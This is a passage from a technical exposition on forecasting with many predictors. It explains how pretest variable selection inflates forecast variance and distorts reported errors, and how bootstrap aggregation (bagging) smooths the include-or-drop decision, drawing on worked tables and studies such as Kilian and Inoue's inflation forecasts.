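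Counting how often two predictors are selected together can show whether they replace each other. Heinze and colleagues found that thigh and biceps were selected together in 14% of resamples, compared with about 21% expected from their separate selection frequencies if the decisions were independent. Thigh and hip were selected together in 29% of resamples, compared with an expected 20%, which suggests that each is more useful when the other is present.

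The bootstrap treats the sample as if it were the population, so across resamples the t-statistic varies around its observed value, not around τ. A predictor with an observed t-statistic of 1.96 will therefore be selected in about 50% of resamples at the 5% level, whatever its true strength. When the predictors are uncorrelated, this inclusion frequency is just the t-statistic on a different scale. It adds information mainly when predictors are correlated or the selection has several steps.

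For the same reason, the bootstrap exaggerates how often a pretest would keep a useless predictor. *Bootstrap-Based Variance Estimators for a Bagging Predictor* (Duan, 2011) shows this for the estimate of a mean whose true value is zero. The original t-statistic varies around zero with a variance of 1, and resampling roughly doubles that variance, so a critical value of 1.96 acts like one of 1.39. The estimate then passes the test in about 17% of resamples on average instead of 5%.

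An alternative is to draw half of the observations without replacement. This gives the right average for a useless predictor, but a sample half as long reduces every strength by a factor of √2, so strong predictors look less reliable than they are. The same normal approximation gives these averages for a 5% test:

| Strength (τ) | True pass rate | Average bootstrap frequency | Average half-sample frequency |
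|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 17% | 5% |
| 1 | 17% | 27% | 11% |
| 2 | 52% | 51% | 29% |
| 3 | 85% | 77% | 56% |

Simulations in *Selection of variables for multivariable models* (Wallisch, Dunkler and colleagues, 2020) show the same pattern. With 17 candidates, of which eight mattered, half-samples gave nearly unbiased estimates of how often the irrelevant predictors were selected, and the bootstrap was closer for the relevant ones. Wallisch and colleagues recommend half-samples overall, partly because the bootstrap gave very poor estimates of how often the procedure selects a whole set. With 750 observations, backward elimination selected exactly the right eight predictors in 18.8% of samples, while the estimates were 12.4% from half-samples and 2.4% from the bootstrap. In the body-fat example, the selected set came up in only 1.9% of bootstrap resamples, which probably makes the selection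 look more fragile than it is.

### Counts over rolling windows

Economists more often count selections over rolling windows. They select predictors using, say, the latest 240 months, move the window forward one month, select again, and record how often each predictor appears. Wang and colleagues did this for US industrial production, employment and consumer prices, using 48 windows to forecast 2015 to 2018. Their 768 candidates were 128 monthly series and five lags of each.

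They report how often forward selection chose predictors for forecasting industrial production three months ahead. Three predictors were chosen in all or almost all of the 48 windows: the output of durable materials (48), the dividend yield on stocks (48), and the gap between the three-month Treasury rate and the federal funds rate, lagged five months (46). Another 14 were chosen in 12 to 30 windows, including the gaps between the federal funds rate and two other interest rates (25 and 24).

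The 48 windows overlap heavily, so they are far from independent samples. Neighbouring windows share 239 of their 240 months, and the first and last share 193. If a predictor's strength equals the critical value, pretests on the first and last windows would give different decisions only about 20% of the time, compared with 50% for independent samples. Selecting the same predictor in all 48 windows is therefore weak evidence that forward selection would choose it again from another twenty years of data.

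Low counts are also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues leave out predictors selected in fewer than 12 windows, on the grounds that they have no systematic predictive power. But if the regression includes a different one of five near-duplicates from window to window, each may be selected in fewer than 12 windows even though the forecast always needs one of them. It is safer to count how often at least one member of a related group, such as the interest-rate gaps, is selected.

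Selections may also change because the economy has changed. Wang and colleagues note that relations among economic variables may differ between periods. A predictor selected in 24 windows may have come and gone throughout, or it may have been selected in the first 24 windows and never again. The second pattern looks more like a lasting change, but a borderline predictor can easily produce it too, because its t-statistic moves slowly across overlapping windows and may cross the critical value only once.

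Comparing a predictor's estimated coefficients across samples is a better way to judge whether its true coefficient has changed than comparing the include-or-drop decisions. Suppose a predictor has a t-statistic of 2.5 in one decade and 0.5 in the next, with the same standard error. It passes in the first decade and fails in the second, but the difference between the estimates is 1.4 times its own standard error, which is within ordinary sampling variation. The t-statistics would have to differ by about 2.8 for the change to be significant at the 5% level. For overlapping windows, the forecaster can simulate data with constant coefficients, run the same rolling selection on them, and check whether the real selections change more often than the simulated ones.

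### An unstable set and an unstable forecast

A forecaster who cares only about next month's inflation may not mind if hours worked replaces industrial production. If the regression keeps one indicator with coefficient b, replacing it with the other typically changes the forecast by |b|√(2(1 − ρ)). In the example with 120 months of data and a correlation of 0.9, b is about 0.35σ and the change is about 0.16σ. With a correlation of 0.99, the change would be about 0.05σ. Dropping both indicators would change the forecast by about 0.35σ. On average, the forecast is equally accurate whichever indicator the forecaster keeps. By the break-even rule, it is slightly more accurate with one than with both, because each has a strength of only 0.87 when the other is present.

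If a predictor has no close substitute, no other predictor makes up for the loss when it is dropped. Its coefficient is about 0.18σ if it only just passes a 5% test and zero if it only just fails, so a tiny change in the data can change the forecast by about 0.18σ for every standard deviation the predictor is from its mean.

Regressions with similar fit can differ greatly in accuracy, so similar fit does not show that changes in the selected set are harmless. In the body-fat example, adjusted R² was 74.0% with all 13 measurements and 74.2% with the selected seven, which suggests that the measurements are largely interchangeable. But Breiman tested a simulated sample by leaving out each of the 60 observations in turn and using forward selection to choose six predictors each time. The true errors of the resulting 60 regressions varied about ten times as much as their sums of squared residuals.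 With the garrote, the two varied by about the same amount.

The forecaster can check this by recording next month's forecast in each resample along with the selected predictors. Some of the variation in these forecasts comes from estimating the coefficients and would occur without selection, so the full-model forecasts from the same resamples are a useful comparison. If the selected predictors change a lot but the forecasts hardly move, the instability is a problem for identifying which indicators drive inflation but much less of a problem for forecasting it.

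## How selection changes the variance of the forecast

An unstable selection harms a forecaster only if it adds to the MSFE, and for a single predictor a short calculation shows how much it adds. Measure the least-squares coefficient in units of its standard error. It then equals the t-statistic, t, which has a normal distribution with mean τ and variance 1 (treating the noise variance as known). In the same units, the pretest coefficient is

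t̃ = t · I(|t| > c)

where I is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Now write t as τ + Z, where Z is a standard normal variable. The error of t̃ is Z if the predictor passes its test and −τ if it fails. Let p be the probability of passing, as before, and φ(z) the standard normal density. Averaging over both cases gives

mean of t̃ = τp + φ(c − τ) − φ(c + τ)

mean squared error of t̃ = p + τ²(1 − p) + (c − τ)φ(c − τ) + (c + τ)φ(c + τ)

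The bias is the mean minus τ, and the variance is the mean squared error minus the squared bias. One unit of mean squared error is worth σ²/T in the MSFE, which is what a coefficient costs in the full model. For a 5% test, with c = 1.96, the formulas give:

| Strength (τ) | Mean of pretest coefficient | Variance | Mean squared error | Error if always kept | Error if always dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
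| 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 1.26 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 2.11 | 2.44 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 1.91 | 1.95 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 3.97 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1 | 16 |

Selection therefore lowers the variance below the full model's for irrelevant predictors and raises it above the full model's for predictors of moderate strength. The two variances are equal at a strength of about 1.07. The pretest coefficient is also biased towards zero, so its mean squared error starts to exceed the full model's at a lower strength, about 0.84. This error peaks at 2.46 when the strength is about 2.2, then falls towards the full model's value of 1 because a very strong predictor almost always passes the test.

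Dropping a predictor reduces variance if the forecaster decides to drop it before looking at the data, because the coefficient is then zero in every sample. If the decision depends on the data, the coefficient is zero in some samples and large in others.

### Where the extra variance comes from

A predictor with a strength of 2 passes a 5% test in 52% of samples, and its estimate in those samples averages 2.77. In the other 48%, its coefficient is set to zero. The jump between 0 and 2.77 contributes 0.52 × 0.48 × 2.77², or about 1.92, of the coefficient's total variance of 2.11. The remaining 0.19 comes from variation among the estimates that pass. In *Analyzing Bagging*, Bühlmann and Yu (2002) describe estimation after testing as a hard decision and attribute its instability to this kind of jump.

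If we kept the predictor at random, with the same probability p as the t-test but regardless of the sample, the mean squared error would be p + τ²(1 − p). This is the first half of the formula. The second half is the effect of using the same estimate both to choose the predictor and to forecast.

Selecting by coin includes an irrelevant predictor 5% of the time. Its squared estimate averages 1 in those samples, so it adds 0.05 to the forecast variance. Selecting by t-test also includes the predictor 5% of the time but adds 0.28, because the predictor passes only when its estimate happens to be far from zero. The squared estimate averages 5.6 in those samples, and 5% of 5.6 is 0.28.

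At a strength of 1, the break-even point, keeping and dropping the predictor are equally good, so choosing between them by coin toss gives an expected loss of 1 whatever the coin's odds. The 5% t-test does worse, with an expected loss of 1.26. At a strength of 2 the two methods are almost level (2.44 for the test and 2.45 for the coin), and at 3 the test does better (1.95 for the test and 2.19 for the coin).

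Pretesting produces smaller errors when the sign of the coefficient is known in advance. Lukas and Hillebrand study a one-sided pretest, which keeps the predictor only if t is above c, for cases where economic theory gives the sign. At the 5% level, the critical value falls to 1.64. Without its terms for the lower tail, the formula gives errors of 0.22, 1.21, 1.95 and 1.49 for strengths of 0, 1, 2 and 3, all lower than with the two-sided test.

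### How much worse a strict test can be

When a predictor's strength equals the critical value c, it passes the test in half of all samples, and the mean squared error is close to (1 + c²)/2, which is 2.4 for a 5% test and 3.8 for a 1% test. The stricter test gives a lower error for irrelevant predictors but a higher one for predictors near its threshold.

BIC has a critical value of √(ln T), so its error at the threshold is about (1 + ln T)/2. This is 2.9 with 120 observations, 4.2 with 1,600 and 5.1 with 10,000, and it grows without limit as T increases. BIC is a consistent selection rule, meaning that the probability of choosing exactly the right predictors tends to 1 as the sample grows. More generally, *Empirical MSE Minimization to Estimate a Scalar Parameter* (2020) cites work by Leeb and Pötscher showing that the worst-case error grows without bound as a selection rule approaches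 consistency. Both results can hold because consistency describes a fixed coefficient as T grows, while the worst case occurs at ever smaller coefficients, which remain near the threshold.

The same hump appears outside forecasting. In *Adapting to Misspecification*, Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023) study the choice between a precise estimate that may be biased and a noisier, unbiased one. Their main example is the effect of an additional newspaper on voter turnout in US presidential elections. The precise estimate is 0.26 percentage points with a standard error of 0.09, and the unbiased one is 0.43 with a standard error of 0.14. A pretest with a critical value of 1.96 does well if the precise estimate has no bias. If its bias is about 1.96 times the standard error of the difference between the two estimates, the pretest's mean squared error is 75% higher than that of always using the unbiased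 estimate. The increase at the same point in the calculation above is 142%. It is smaller in the newspaper example partly because the two estimates share some estimation error, which the choice between them doesn't affect.

### When the tested predictor is correlated with others

Dropping a predictor also changes the coefficients of the predictors correlated with it. Magnus (1999), in *The traditional pretest estimator*, analyses this problem for a regression where the researcher cares about some coefficients and uses a t-test to decide whether to keep one more variable.

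Suppose the inflation forecaster always keeps industrial production and tests hours worked, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. If hours has a strength of 2 in the full regression, the variance of production's coefficient is 5.3σ²/T when hours is always included and about 10σ²/T when hours is kept only if it is significant at the 5% level. This increase should concern a researcher who wants to interpret production's coefficient.

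The forecast suffers less, because errors in the two coefficients partly cancel. It can be written as

b x₁ + d (x₂ − ρx₁)

where x₁ is production, x₂ is hours and ρ is their correlation. Here b is production's coefficient in a regression without hours, and d is the pretest coefficient on hours. The estimate b is independent of d, and x₂ − ρx₁ is the part of hours that production can't predict. Working through the variances, b costs σ²/T and d costs σ²/T times the mean squared error in the table. The correlation matters only through the strength of hours in the full regression. So the table still applies to a single test on a correlated predictor, though not to a long stepwise search, in which each test depends on the ones before it.

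### A forecast with 30 predictors

If the 30 indicators are uncorrelated, their contributions to the MSFE add up, so the forecaster can sum the mean squared errors and multiply by σ²/120. The next table shows the results for several sets of strengths, using t-tests at the 5% level and no joint F-test. Each figure is the amount added to the unavoidable noise σ².

| Strengths of the 30 predictors | No-predictor forecast | Full model | Pretest |
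|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0 | 0.25σ² | 0.07σ² |
| One of 3, the rest 0 | 0.08σ² | 0.25σ² | 0.08σ² |
| Five of 3, the rest 0.5 | 0.43σ² | 0.25σ² | 0.20σ² |
| Ten of 2, the rest 0 | 0.33σ² | 0.25σ² | 0.25σ² |
| All 1 | 0.25σ² | 0.25σ² | 0.31σ² |
| All 2 | 1.00σ² | 0.25σ² | 0.61σ² |
| All 3 | 2.25σ² | 0.25σ² | 0.49σ² |

When every predictor has strength 2, pretesting adds 0.61σ² to the MSFE, more than twice what the full model adds. Variance accounts for 0.53σ² of this and squared bias for the other 0.08σ². Pretesting still beats dropping every predictor, so a forecaster who made only that comparison would conclude that selection had worked well.

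With five strong predictors and 25 weak ones, the pretest adds 0.20σ², compared with 0.09σ² from keeping exactly the strong five. It sometimes drops a strong predictor and usually keeps a couple of weak ones with exaggerated coefficients. The pretest is still better than the full model, but it achieves only about a third of the possible improvement.

With 20 irrelevant predictors and ten of strength 2, the pretest and the full model perform equally well. The pretest does better when there are fewer than ten useful predictors, and the full model does better when there are more. If the useful predictors have a strength of 3 instead, the two methods perform equally well at about 13. Pretesting therefore relies on most of the candidates being close to worthless.

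When only one of the 30 predictors is useful, with strength 3, the pretest usually keeps it but still adds slightly more error than dropping all 30 (0.084σ² against 0.075σ²). The 29 irrelevant predictors together add 0.067σ², almost as much as omitting the useful one would. If all 30 were irrelevant, a joint F-test would cut the error they add from 0.07σ² to roughly 0.01σ². When every predictor has strength 2, the F-test almost always rejects, so it changes almost nothing.

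These figures assume that the predictors are uncorrelated in the sample as well as in the population. Chance correlations in a sample of 120 raise the full model's excess forecast error from 0.25σ² to 0.34σ² (see the first section). They also raise the excess error from pretesting, by an amount that depends on the exact selection procedure.

### The error that the forecaster reports

After selecting predictors, most forecasters report the standard error their software prints for the final regression. The software estimates the noise variance from the residuals and adds σ²/T for each coefficient, as if the forecaster had chosen the predictors before seeing the data.

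In *Forecast Accuracy after Pretesting with an Application to the Stock Market*, Danilov and Magnus (2004) derive explicit expressions for the error from ignoring the pretest and apply them to a regression that forecasts stock returns. They find that the forecasts are much less reliable than the conventional calculation suggests.

With one predictor, the problem is small. In the stock-return process that Clark and McCracken simulated, always or never using a predictor of break-even strength adds 0.075 to the MSFE, and using a 5% test to decide adds 0.094. The software would report an addition of about 0.02 on average. The difference is too small to notice next to the noise variance of 18.0.

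With 30 candidates it becomes noticeable. The figures below use the same assumptions as the previous table but include the unavoidable noise.

| Strengths of the 30 predictors | MSFE reported after selection | Actual MSFE |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0.95σ² | 1.07σ² |
| Ten of 2, the rest 0 | 1.04σ² | 1.25σ² |
| All 1 | 1.06σ² | 1.31σ² |
| All 2 | 1.24σ² | 1.61σ² |
| All 3 | 1.29σ² | 1.49σ² |

The first row shows a form of Freedman's paradox. The indicators are worthless and using them makes the forecast worse than the mean, yet the reported error is below the noise variance. When every strength is 2, the effects of the dropped predictors end up in the residuals, so the estimated noise variance is about 10% too high. This offsets part of the understatement in the reported error. The software still adds estimation variance for only about 15 coefficients, at σ²/120 each, and omits the variance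 from the jumps.

In these examples, a nominal 95% forecast interval would contain the outcome between 91% and 94% of the time. *Freedman's paradox* has much worse consequences for intervals around coefficients, and *On Various Confidence Intervals Post-Model-Selection* (2014) lists many studies of how selection damages them. The coverage of forecast intervals falls less because most of the forecast error is noise, which selection doesn't affect.

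But these rates are averages over ordinary months. The amount a wrong coefficient adds to the MSFE is proportional to the square of its predictor's distance from the mean. Suppose every strength is 2 and every indicator is two standard deviations from its mean, some above and some below, independently of the coefficients' signs. Pretesting then adds about 2.4σ² to the MSFE, and a nominal 95% interval contains the outcome only about 83% of the time. The reported error is least reliable in unusual months, when a forecaster probably needs it most.

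### Why the sample can't supply the correct error

The forecaster can't simply replace the software's formula with the right one, because the right one contains τ, the indicator's unknown strength. Suppose an indicator has a t-statistic of 1.5. Strengths of 0.5 and 2.5 are each one standard deviation away and fit the sample equally well, but the pretest's mean squared error is 0.56 at a strength of 0.5 and 2.36 at 2.5.

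Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Can One Estimate The Unconditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?*, prove that a larger sample doesn't remove this difficulty. They consider the distribution of an estimate over repeated samples when the researcher selects the model anew in each one. Consistent estimators of this distribution are easy to construct, and their error goes to zero as T grows for any fixed set of coefficients. But the error doesn't shrink at the same rate for all coefficients. At every sample size, the estimated distribution is badly wrong for some coefficients within a distance proportional to 1/√T of a smaller model. For any consistent estimator, the worst-case probability of an error larger than some fixed amount tends to 1.

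Their argument uses two sets of coefficients that differ by an amount proportional to 1/√T. No method can reliably tell apart the samples that the two sets generate, however large T is, but the pretest estimates have clearly different distributions in the two cases. A method that gives the right distribution for one set will therefore give nearly the same answer for the other, where that answer is wrong. A longer sample makes the standard error smaller, but the t-statistic still varies around τ with a standard deviation of 1.

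The result covers forecasts as well as coefficients. It always applies if every predictor is subject to selection. If the forecaster keeps some predictors regardless, it applies unless all the candidate regressions forecast equally well in large samples, in which case there is little reason to select. Leeb and Pötscher add that similar results hold for estimates of the bias and the mean squared error. In *Can one estimate the conditional distribution of post-model-selection estimators?*, Leeb and Pötscher (2006) prove a corresponding result for the distribution conditional on the selected model.

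The forecaster also cannot rely on a normal distribution after selection. A single pretest coefficient is exactly zero in some samples and never lies between zero and the smallest value that passes. Leeb (2006) derives the distribution of a forecast after selection, which is more complicated than the normal distribution without selection and can have two peaks. For coefficients near the threshold, the actual distribution can be far from normal at any given T, even under consistent rules such as BIC. Estimates under these rules are normal in the limit, as if the researcher had known the right model from the start. Leeb and Pötscher (2005), in *Model Selection and Inference*, call it a myth that selection therefore has no effect on inference in large samples.

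These theorems cover the worst case and don't imply that every estimate of the forecast error is useless. The problem disappears for very strong predictors. But the worst case occurs when predictors are near the threshold, and a forecaster with 30 economic indicators should expect several to be there.

### Repeating the selection

The forecaster can treat selection as part of the estimation and repeat it in every bootstrap sample. The bootstrap used for inclusion frequencies already does this, and the spread of its forecasts estimates their variance. Selecting once and resampling only the final regression would repeat the software's mistake of treating the selected predictors as fixed.

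For a single coefficient, the normal approximation shows how well this works on average. The conventional formula in the table counts a variance of 1 when the predictor passes the t-test and 0 when it fails.

| Strength (τ) | True variance | Conventional formula, average | Selection repeated in each resample, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 2.11 | 0.52 | 1.61 |
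| 3 | 1.91 | 0.85 | 1.67 |

Repeating the selection in each bootstrap sample estimates the variance from useful predictors much more accurately than the conventional formula does, but overstates the variance from irrelevant ones. With ten predictors of strength 2 and 20 of strength 0, the errors nearly cancel. The true forecast variance is 0.22σ², the bootstrap estimate averages 0.27σ², and the conventional formula gives 0.05σ². The bootstrap estimate could be far off in any one sample.

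Leeb and Pötscher stress that their theorem also applies to resampling, because it covers every estimator, including randomised ones. The standard bootstrap is typically inconsistent here. Drawing smaller subsamples is typically consistent, but it has the same worst-case problem. Leeb and Pötscher call three earlier claims of a valid bootstrap after selection, one of them by Kilian (1998) for autoregressions, "at least unsubstantiated". A bootstrap that repeats the selection is best treated as a rough correction to a figure that is usually much too small.

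The forecaster can also split the sample, for example by selecting on the first 60 months and estimating on the last 60. The estimates then no longer depend on the luck that helped a predictor pass its test, and the usual standard errors are right for the coefficients in the chosen regression. *Forecasting with Model Uncertainty* (Hirano and Wright, 2017) includes this scheme in a study of selection with weak predictors, alongside AIC and selection by out-of-sample performance. The drawback is that each half has less information than the full sample. With a 5% test, splitting lowers the mean squared error for an irrelevant predictor from 0.28 to 0.10, but raises it from 2.44 to 3.41 at a strength of 2 and from 1.95 to 5.05 at a strength of 3.

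A pseudo out-of-sample test avoids this loss because it measures the errors of the procedure the forecaster intends to use. At each past date, the forecaster selects predictors using only the data available then, estimates the regression, forecasts the next month and records the error. The average squared error includes the error that selection adds, so the forecaster doesn't need a formula for it.

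The selection has to be repeated at every date. Suppose a forecaster with 240 months of data runs the t-tests once on the whole sample, then estimates on the first 120 months and evaluates on the last 120. An irrelevant predictor that passed the 5% test will appear to lower the MSFE by about 0.011σ² on average, because the test used the evaluation months. On new data, the same coefficient would raise the MSFE by about 0.027σ².

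Even a correct test of this kind is noisy. When every strength is 2, the full model's MSFE is 0.36σ² lower than the pretest's. With 120 evaluation months, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.10σ² if the months are treated as independent. It is larger in practice because neighbouring estimation windows share most of their data, but the forecaster would probably still detect the difference. When every strength is 1, the true difference is only 0.06σ², and the worse method could easily have the lower measured MSFE over the same 120 months.

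## Averaging the pretest over bootstrap samples

Repeating the selection in 1,000 bootstrap samples gives 1,000 forecasts of next month's inflation. Their spread estimates the variance of the pretest forecast. Their average is often a better forecast than the pretest forecast from the original sample. Breiman proposed this kind of averaging, called bagging (short for bootstrap aggregating), in 1996 for methods with unstable include-or-drop decisions.

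With 30 indicators and 120 months of data, the steps are:

1. Arrange the data in rows, each with one month's indicator values and the following month's inflation.
2. Draw blocks of consecutive rows at random, with replacement, until the new sample has 120 rows.
3. Estimate the full regression on the new sample, drop the indicators whose t-statistics fall short of c, and re-estimate.
4. Put this month's actual indicator values into that regression and record the forecast.
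5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and average the forecasts.

*Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) describes essentially the same procedure. The forecaster resamples the past but not this month's indicator values, which are known. Every forecast in step 4 is a weighted sum of the same 30 values, so averaging the forecasts is the same as averaging the coefficients, counting a dropped indicator's coefficient as zero. The bagged forecast therefore comes from a single regression equation that contains nearly all 30 indicators, most with smaller coefficients than least squares would give.

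### Block length, number of draws and critical value

Bagging works as intended only if the coefficients vary between resamples about as much as they would between real samples. With serially correlated data, this depends on the length of the resampled blocks. Blocks of L months preserve roughly a fraction 1 − j/L of the covariance between observations j months apart, while drawing single months preserves none.

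In the earlier example of inflation over the next 12 months, the predictor has an autocorrelation of 0.9 and the true standard error is 2.9 times the usual one. If the forecaster draws single months, the spread of the coefficient across resamples is only about 35% of the true standard error. Six-month blocks raise this to 72%, 12-month blocks to 86% and 24-month blocks to 93%. But 120 months contain only five separate blocks of 24, so with blocks this long the resamples all draw on very few distinct stretches of history. Lukas and Hillebrand set the block length with Politis and White's (2004) automatic rule.

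The number of draws matters less. When a predictor's t-statistic is near the critical value, its coefficient has a variance of about 2.1 across resamples, in squared standard errors. Averaging over B draws leaves simulation noise with a variance of 2.1/B, or 0.02 with 100 draws, compared with a sampling variance of 1 for the least-squares coefficient. Even if all 30 predictors were near the critical value, the noise from 100 draws would add about 0.005σ² to the MSFE, and with 1,000 draws it would add a tenth of that. Lukas and Hillebrand used 299 draws in their simulations.

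The critical value c determines how much bagging shrinks the coefficients. If c is zero, every predictor passes in every resample, and the average is approximately the full-model forecast. Bagging therefore barely changes the forecast from a method that is already stable. With a higher c, more of the coefficients being averaged are zero.

The forecaster can take c from a conventional significance level or, as Stock and Watson do, choose it by cross-validation. For each date, they estimate the coefficients without that observation and its neighbours (four quarters on either side for a one-quarter-ahead forecast) and predict the value for that date. They then choose the c with the smallest average squared error across dates. Minimising the in-sample errors instead would give c = 0, because least squares without shrinkage always fits the sample best.

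### How averaging smooths the jump

Bühlmann and Yu showed that averaging replaces the pretest's jump at c with a smooth curve. Stock and Watson write the pretest and the bagged forecast in the same form, which makes them easy to compare. When the predictors are uncorrelated, each forecast is

ψ(t₁)β̂₁x₁(T) + ψ(t₂)β̂₂x₂(T) + … + ψ(tₙ)β̂ₙxₙ(T)

where ψ(t) is the weight function introduced earlier, which for the pretest is always 0 or 1.

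For bagging, ψ follows from a formula in the previous section. Across resamples, a predictor's t-statistic has approximately a normal distribution centred on its observed value t, with a variance of 1. The average pretest coefficient across resamples is therefore given by the earlier formula for the mean of t̃, with t in place of τ. Dividing by t gives

ψ(t) = [1 − Φ(c − t)] + Φ(−c − t) + [φ(c − t) − φ(c + t)]/t

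The first two terms are the predictor's inclusion frequency across resamples. The last term is there because the coefficient tends to be larger in the resamples where the predictor passes. At a t-statistic of 1.96, for instance, the predictor passes a 5% test in half the resamples, but bagging keeps 70% of its coefficient.

| t-statistic | Pretest, c = 1.96 | Bagging, c = 1.41 | Bagging, c = 1.96 | Bagging, c = 2.58 |
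|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 1.9 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

When t rises from 1.9 to 2, the pretest weight jumps from 0 to 1, while the bagged weight at the same critical value rises from 0.69 to 0.72. With 120 observations, a rise in t from 1.95 to 1.97 raises the pretest coefficient from zero to about 0.18σ and the bagged coefficient by about 0.002σ.

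Bühlmann and Yu derived their result for a fixed number of predictors and independent errors. Stock and Watson prove that the formula also holds when n grows in proportion to T, as long as n stays below T and the number of draws grows faster than n. Their bootstrap draws from a normal distribution instead of resampling rows. The proof doesn't assume that the data are normal or independent, because the formula describes only what the algorithm does to the least-squares coefficients. They note that a forecaster can use HAC t-statistics in the formula when forecasting several periods ahead, but they use conventional t-statistics in their own forecasts.

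With a single predictor, or with uncorrelated ones, the forecaster can therefore skip the resampling and calculate the weights directly. Lukas and Hillebrand tried both methods with a single predictor and found very similar errors in their simulations and in forecasts of US inflation.

### Which predictors benefit

If the forecaster could average pretest forecasts over many fresh samples from the economy, the sampling variance would disappear and only the bias would remain. Averaging over bootstrap samples can't eliminate this variance, because they are centred on the observed t-statistic, which varies around τ. The bagged coefficient still depends on the original sample, but it no longer jumps when the t-statistic crosses the critical value.

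The next table compares the two methods for a 5% test, using the same normal approximation as before. Errors are in units of σ²/T, so always keeping the predictor gives an error of 1.

| Strength (τ) | Variance, pretest | Variance, bagged | Mean squared error, pretest | Mean squared error, bagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 1.26 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 2.11 | 1.20 | 2.44 | 1.38 |
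| 3 | 1.91 | 1.43 | 1.95 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.21 | 1.27 |

Bagging does better than the plain pretest for strengths between about 0.4 and 3.8, and its largest error is about 1.5, compared with 2.46 for the pretest. At a strength of 2, bagging reduces the bias as well as the variance. The pretest does better outside the 0.4 to 3.8 range. If the true coefficient is zero, the pretest usually drops the predictor, but bagging always keeps at least 28% of the estimate. If the coefficient is very large, the pretest almost always keeps the whole estimate, while bagging still shrinks it in samples where t is low.

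Bagging beats the full model only when the predictor's strength is below about 1.3. The bagged coefficient is still sensitive to the data near the critical value. As t rises from 1.5 to 2.5, the bagged coefficient rises from 0.84 to 2.11 standard errors, a larger increase than in the least-squares coefficient.

For the 30 uncorrelated indicators, the amounts added to the unavoidable noise are:

| Strengths of the 30 predictors | Full model | Pretest | Bagged pretest |
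|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0.25σ² | 0.07σ² | 0.09σ² |
| One of 3, the rest 0 | 0.25σ² | 0.08σ² | 0.10σ² |
| Five of 3, the rest 0.5 | 0.25σ² | 0.20σ² | 0.16σ² |
| Ten of 2, the rest 0 | 0.25σ² | 0.25σ² | 0.18σ² |
| All 1 | 0.25σ² | 0.31σ² | 0.19σ² |
| All 2 | 0.25σ² | 0.61σ² | 0.34σ² |
| All 3 | 0.25σ² | 0.49σ² | 0.38σ² |

When every strength is 1, bagging adds 0.19σ², compared with 0.25σ² from either keeping all the indicators or dropping them all, so it gains something from weak predictors that an include-or-drop decision can't. Halving every least-squares coefficient would do better still, adding about 0.13σ². When every strength is 2 or 3, bagging recovers much of what pretesting loses, but the full model is still better.

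Even this comparison may slightly overstate bagging's accuracy as a general method. Knox and colleagues' point about least squares raises the question of whether some other method is at least as accurate as bagging for every set of coefficients and more accurate for some. Stock and Watson show that no such method exists in large samples if bagging is the best method under some prior distribution of strengths, but they do not show that such a distribution exists.

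### Correlated predictors

When predictors are correlated, the simple weight function no longer applies, but resampling still works. Industrial production and hours worked, for example, have a correlation of 0.9, so backward elimination usually keeps only one of them, and a small change in the data can decide which. If each is selected in about half of the resamples, the bagged forecast gives each about half of their combined coefficient. A small change in the data then shifts the two weights slightly instead of replacing one indicator with the other.

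Bagging can't fully repair a selection rule that discards useful predictors. Suppose both indicators have an observed t-statistic of 0.87 in the full regression, and the forecaster simultaneously drops every indicator that fails its test. Each indicator passes a 5% test in about 14% of resamples, and they almost never pass together. So only about 28% of the resampled regressions contain either indicator, and the bagged forecast keeps roughly that share of their combined effect. With backward elimination, it would keep nearly all of that effect.

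Resampling also lowers the number of candidates that a full regression can handle. Drawing 120 single months with replacement gives only about 76 different months on average, and drawing blocks gives a similar number. With 80 or more candidates, the full regression will usually have no unique solution in a resample, even though it has one in the original data. *Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting* notes that the procedure needs modifying when the candidates outnumber the observations, but in practice the difficulty starts with fewer candidates than that.

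### Forecasting inflation and employment

Kilian and Inoue (2004) developed bagging for forecasts with many weak predictors, where the number of predictors is moderately large but still well below the number of observations. They showed how to apply it to regressions with lags and serially correlated errors, and gave a large-sample justification in which the coefficients are local to zero. In their simulations, bagging tended to reduce the MSFE by a large amount. They also applied it to US consumer price inflation, with indicators of real economic activity as the candidate predictors, and reported that it greatly reduced the MSFE at horizons of one month and one year.

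In a 2005 follow-up study, Kilian and Inoue tested bagging against stronger alternatives, comparing its simulated out-of-sample forecasts with those from factor models, shrinkage estimators, forecast combination and Bayesian model averaging. They bagged both regressions on correlated indicators and factor models, which replace the indicators with a few common components. They found bagging "almost as accurate or more accurate than the best alternatives", but still wrote that large reductions in MSFE were possible relative to existing methods.

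Kilian and Inoue published the study in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2008. According to Lukas and Hillebrand, it found that bagging performed similarly to other methods, such as shrinkage and forecast combination. One of the study's bagging strategies included a factor only if it was significant in a preliminary regression.

So the claim for bagging became more modest between 2004 and 2008, but the findings don't contradict each other. The indicators may greatly improve the forecast when used well, and bagging may be only one of several good ways to use them. The calculation for 30 predictors of strength 1 suggests the same, since bagging beats both the full model and the no-predictor forecast there but loses to halving the coefficients. The strong 2004 result is much weaker evidence for choosing bagging over other forms of shrinkage than it is against plain pretesting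 and ignoring weak indicators. Stock and Watson's later comparison across many US series also found bagging typically more accurate than the pretest, but not more accurate than a forecast from five factors.

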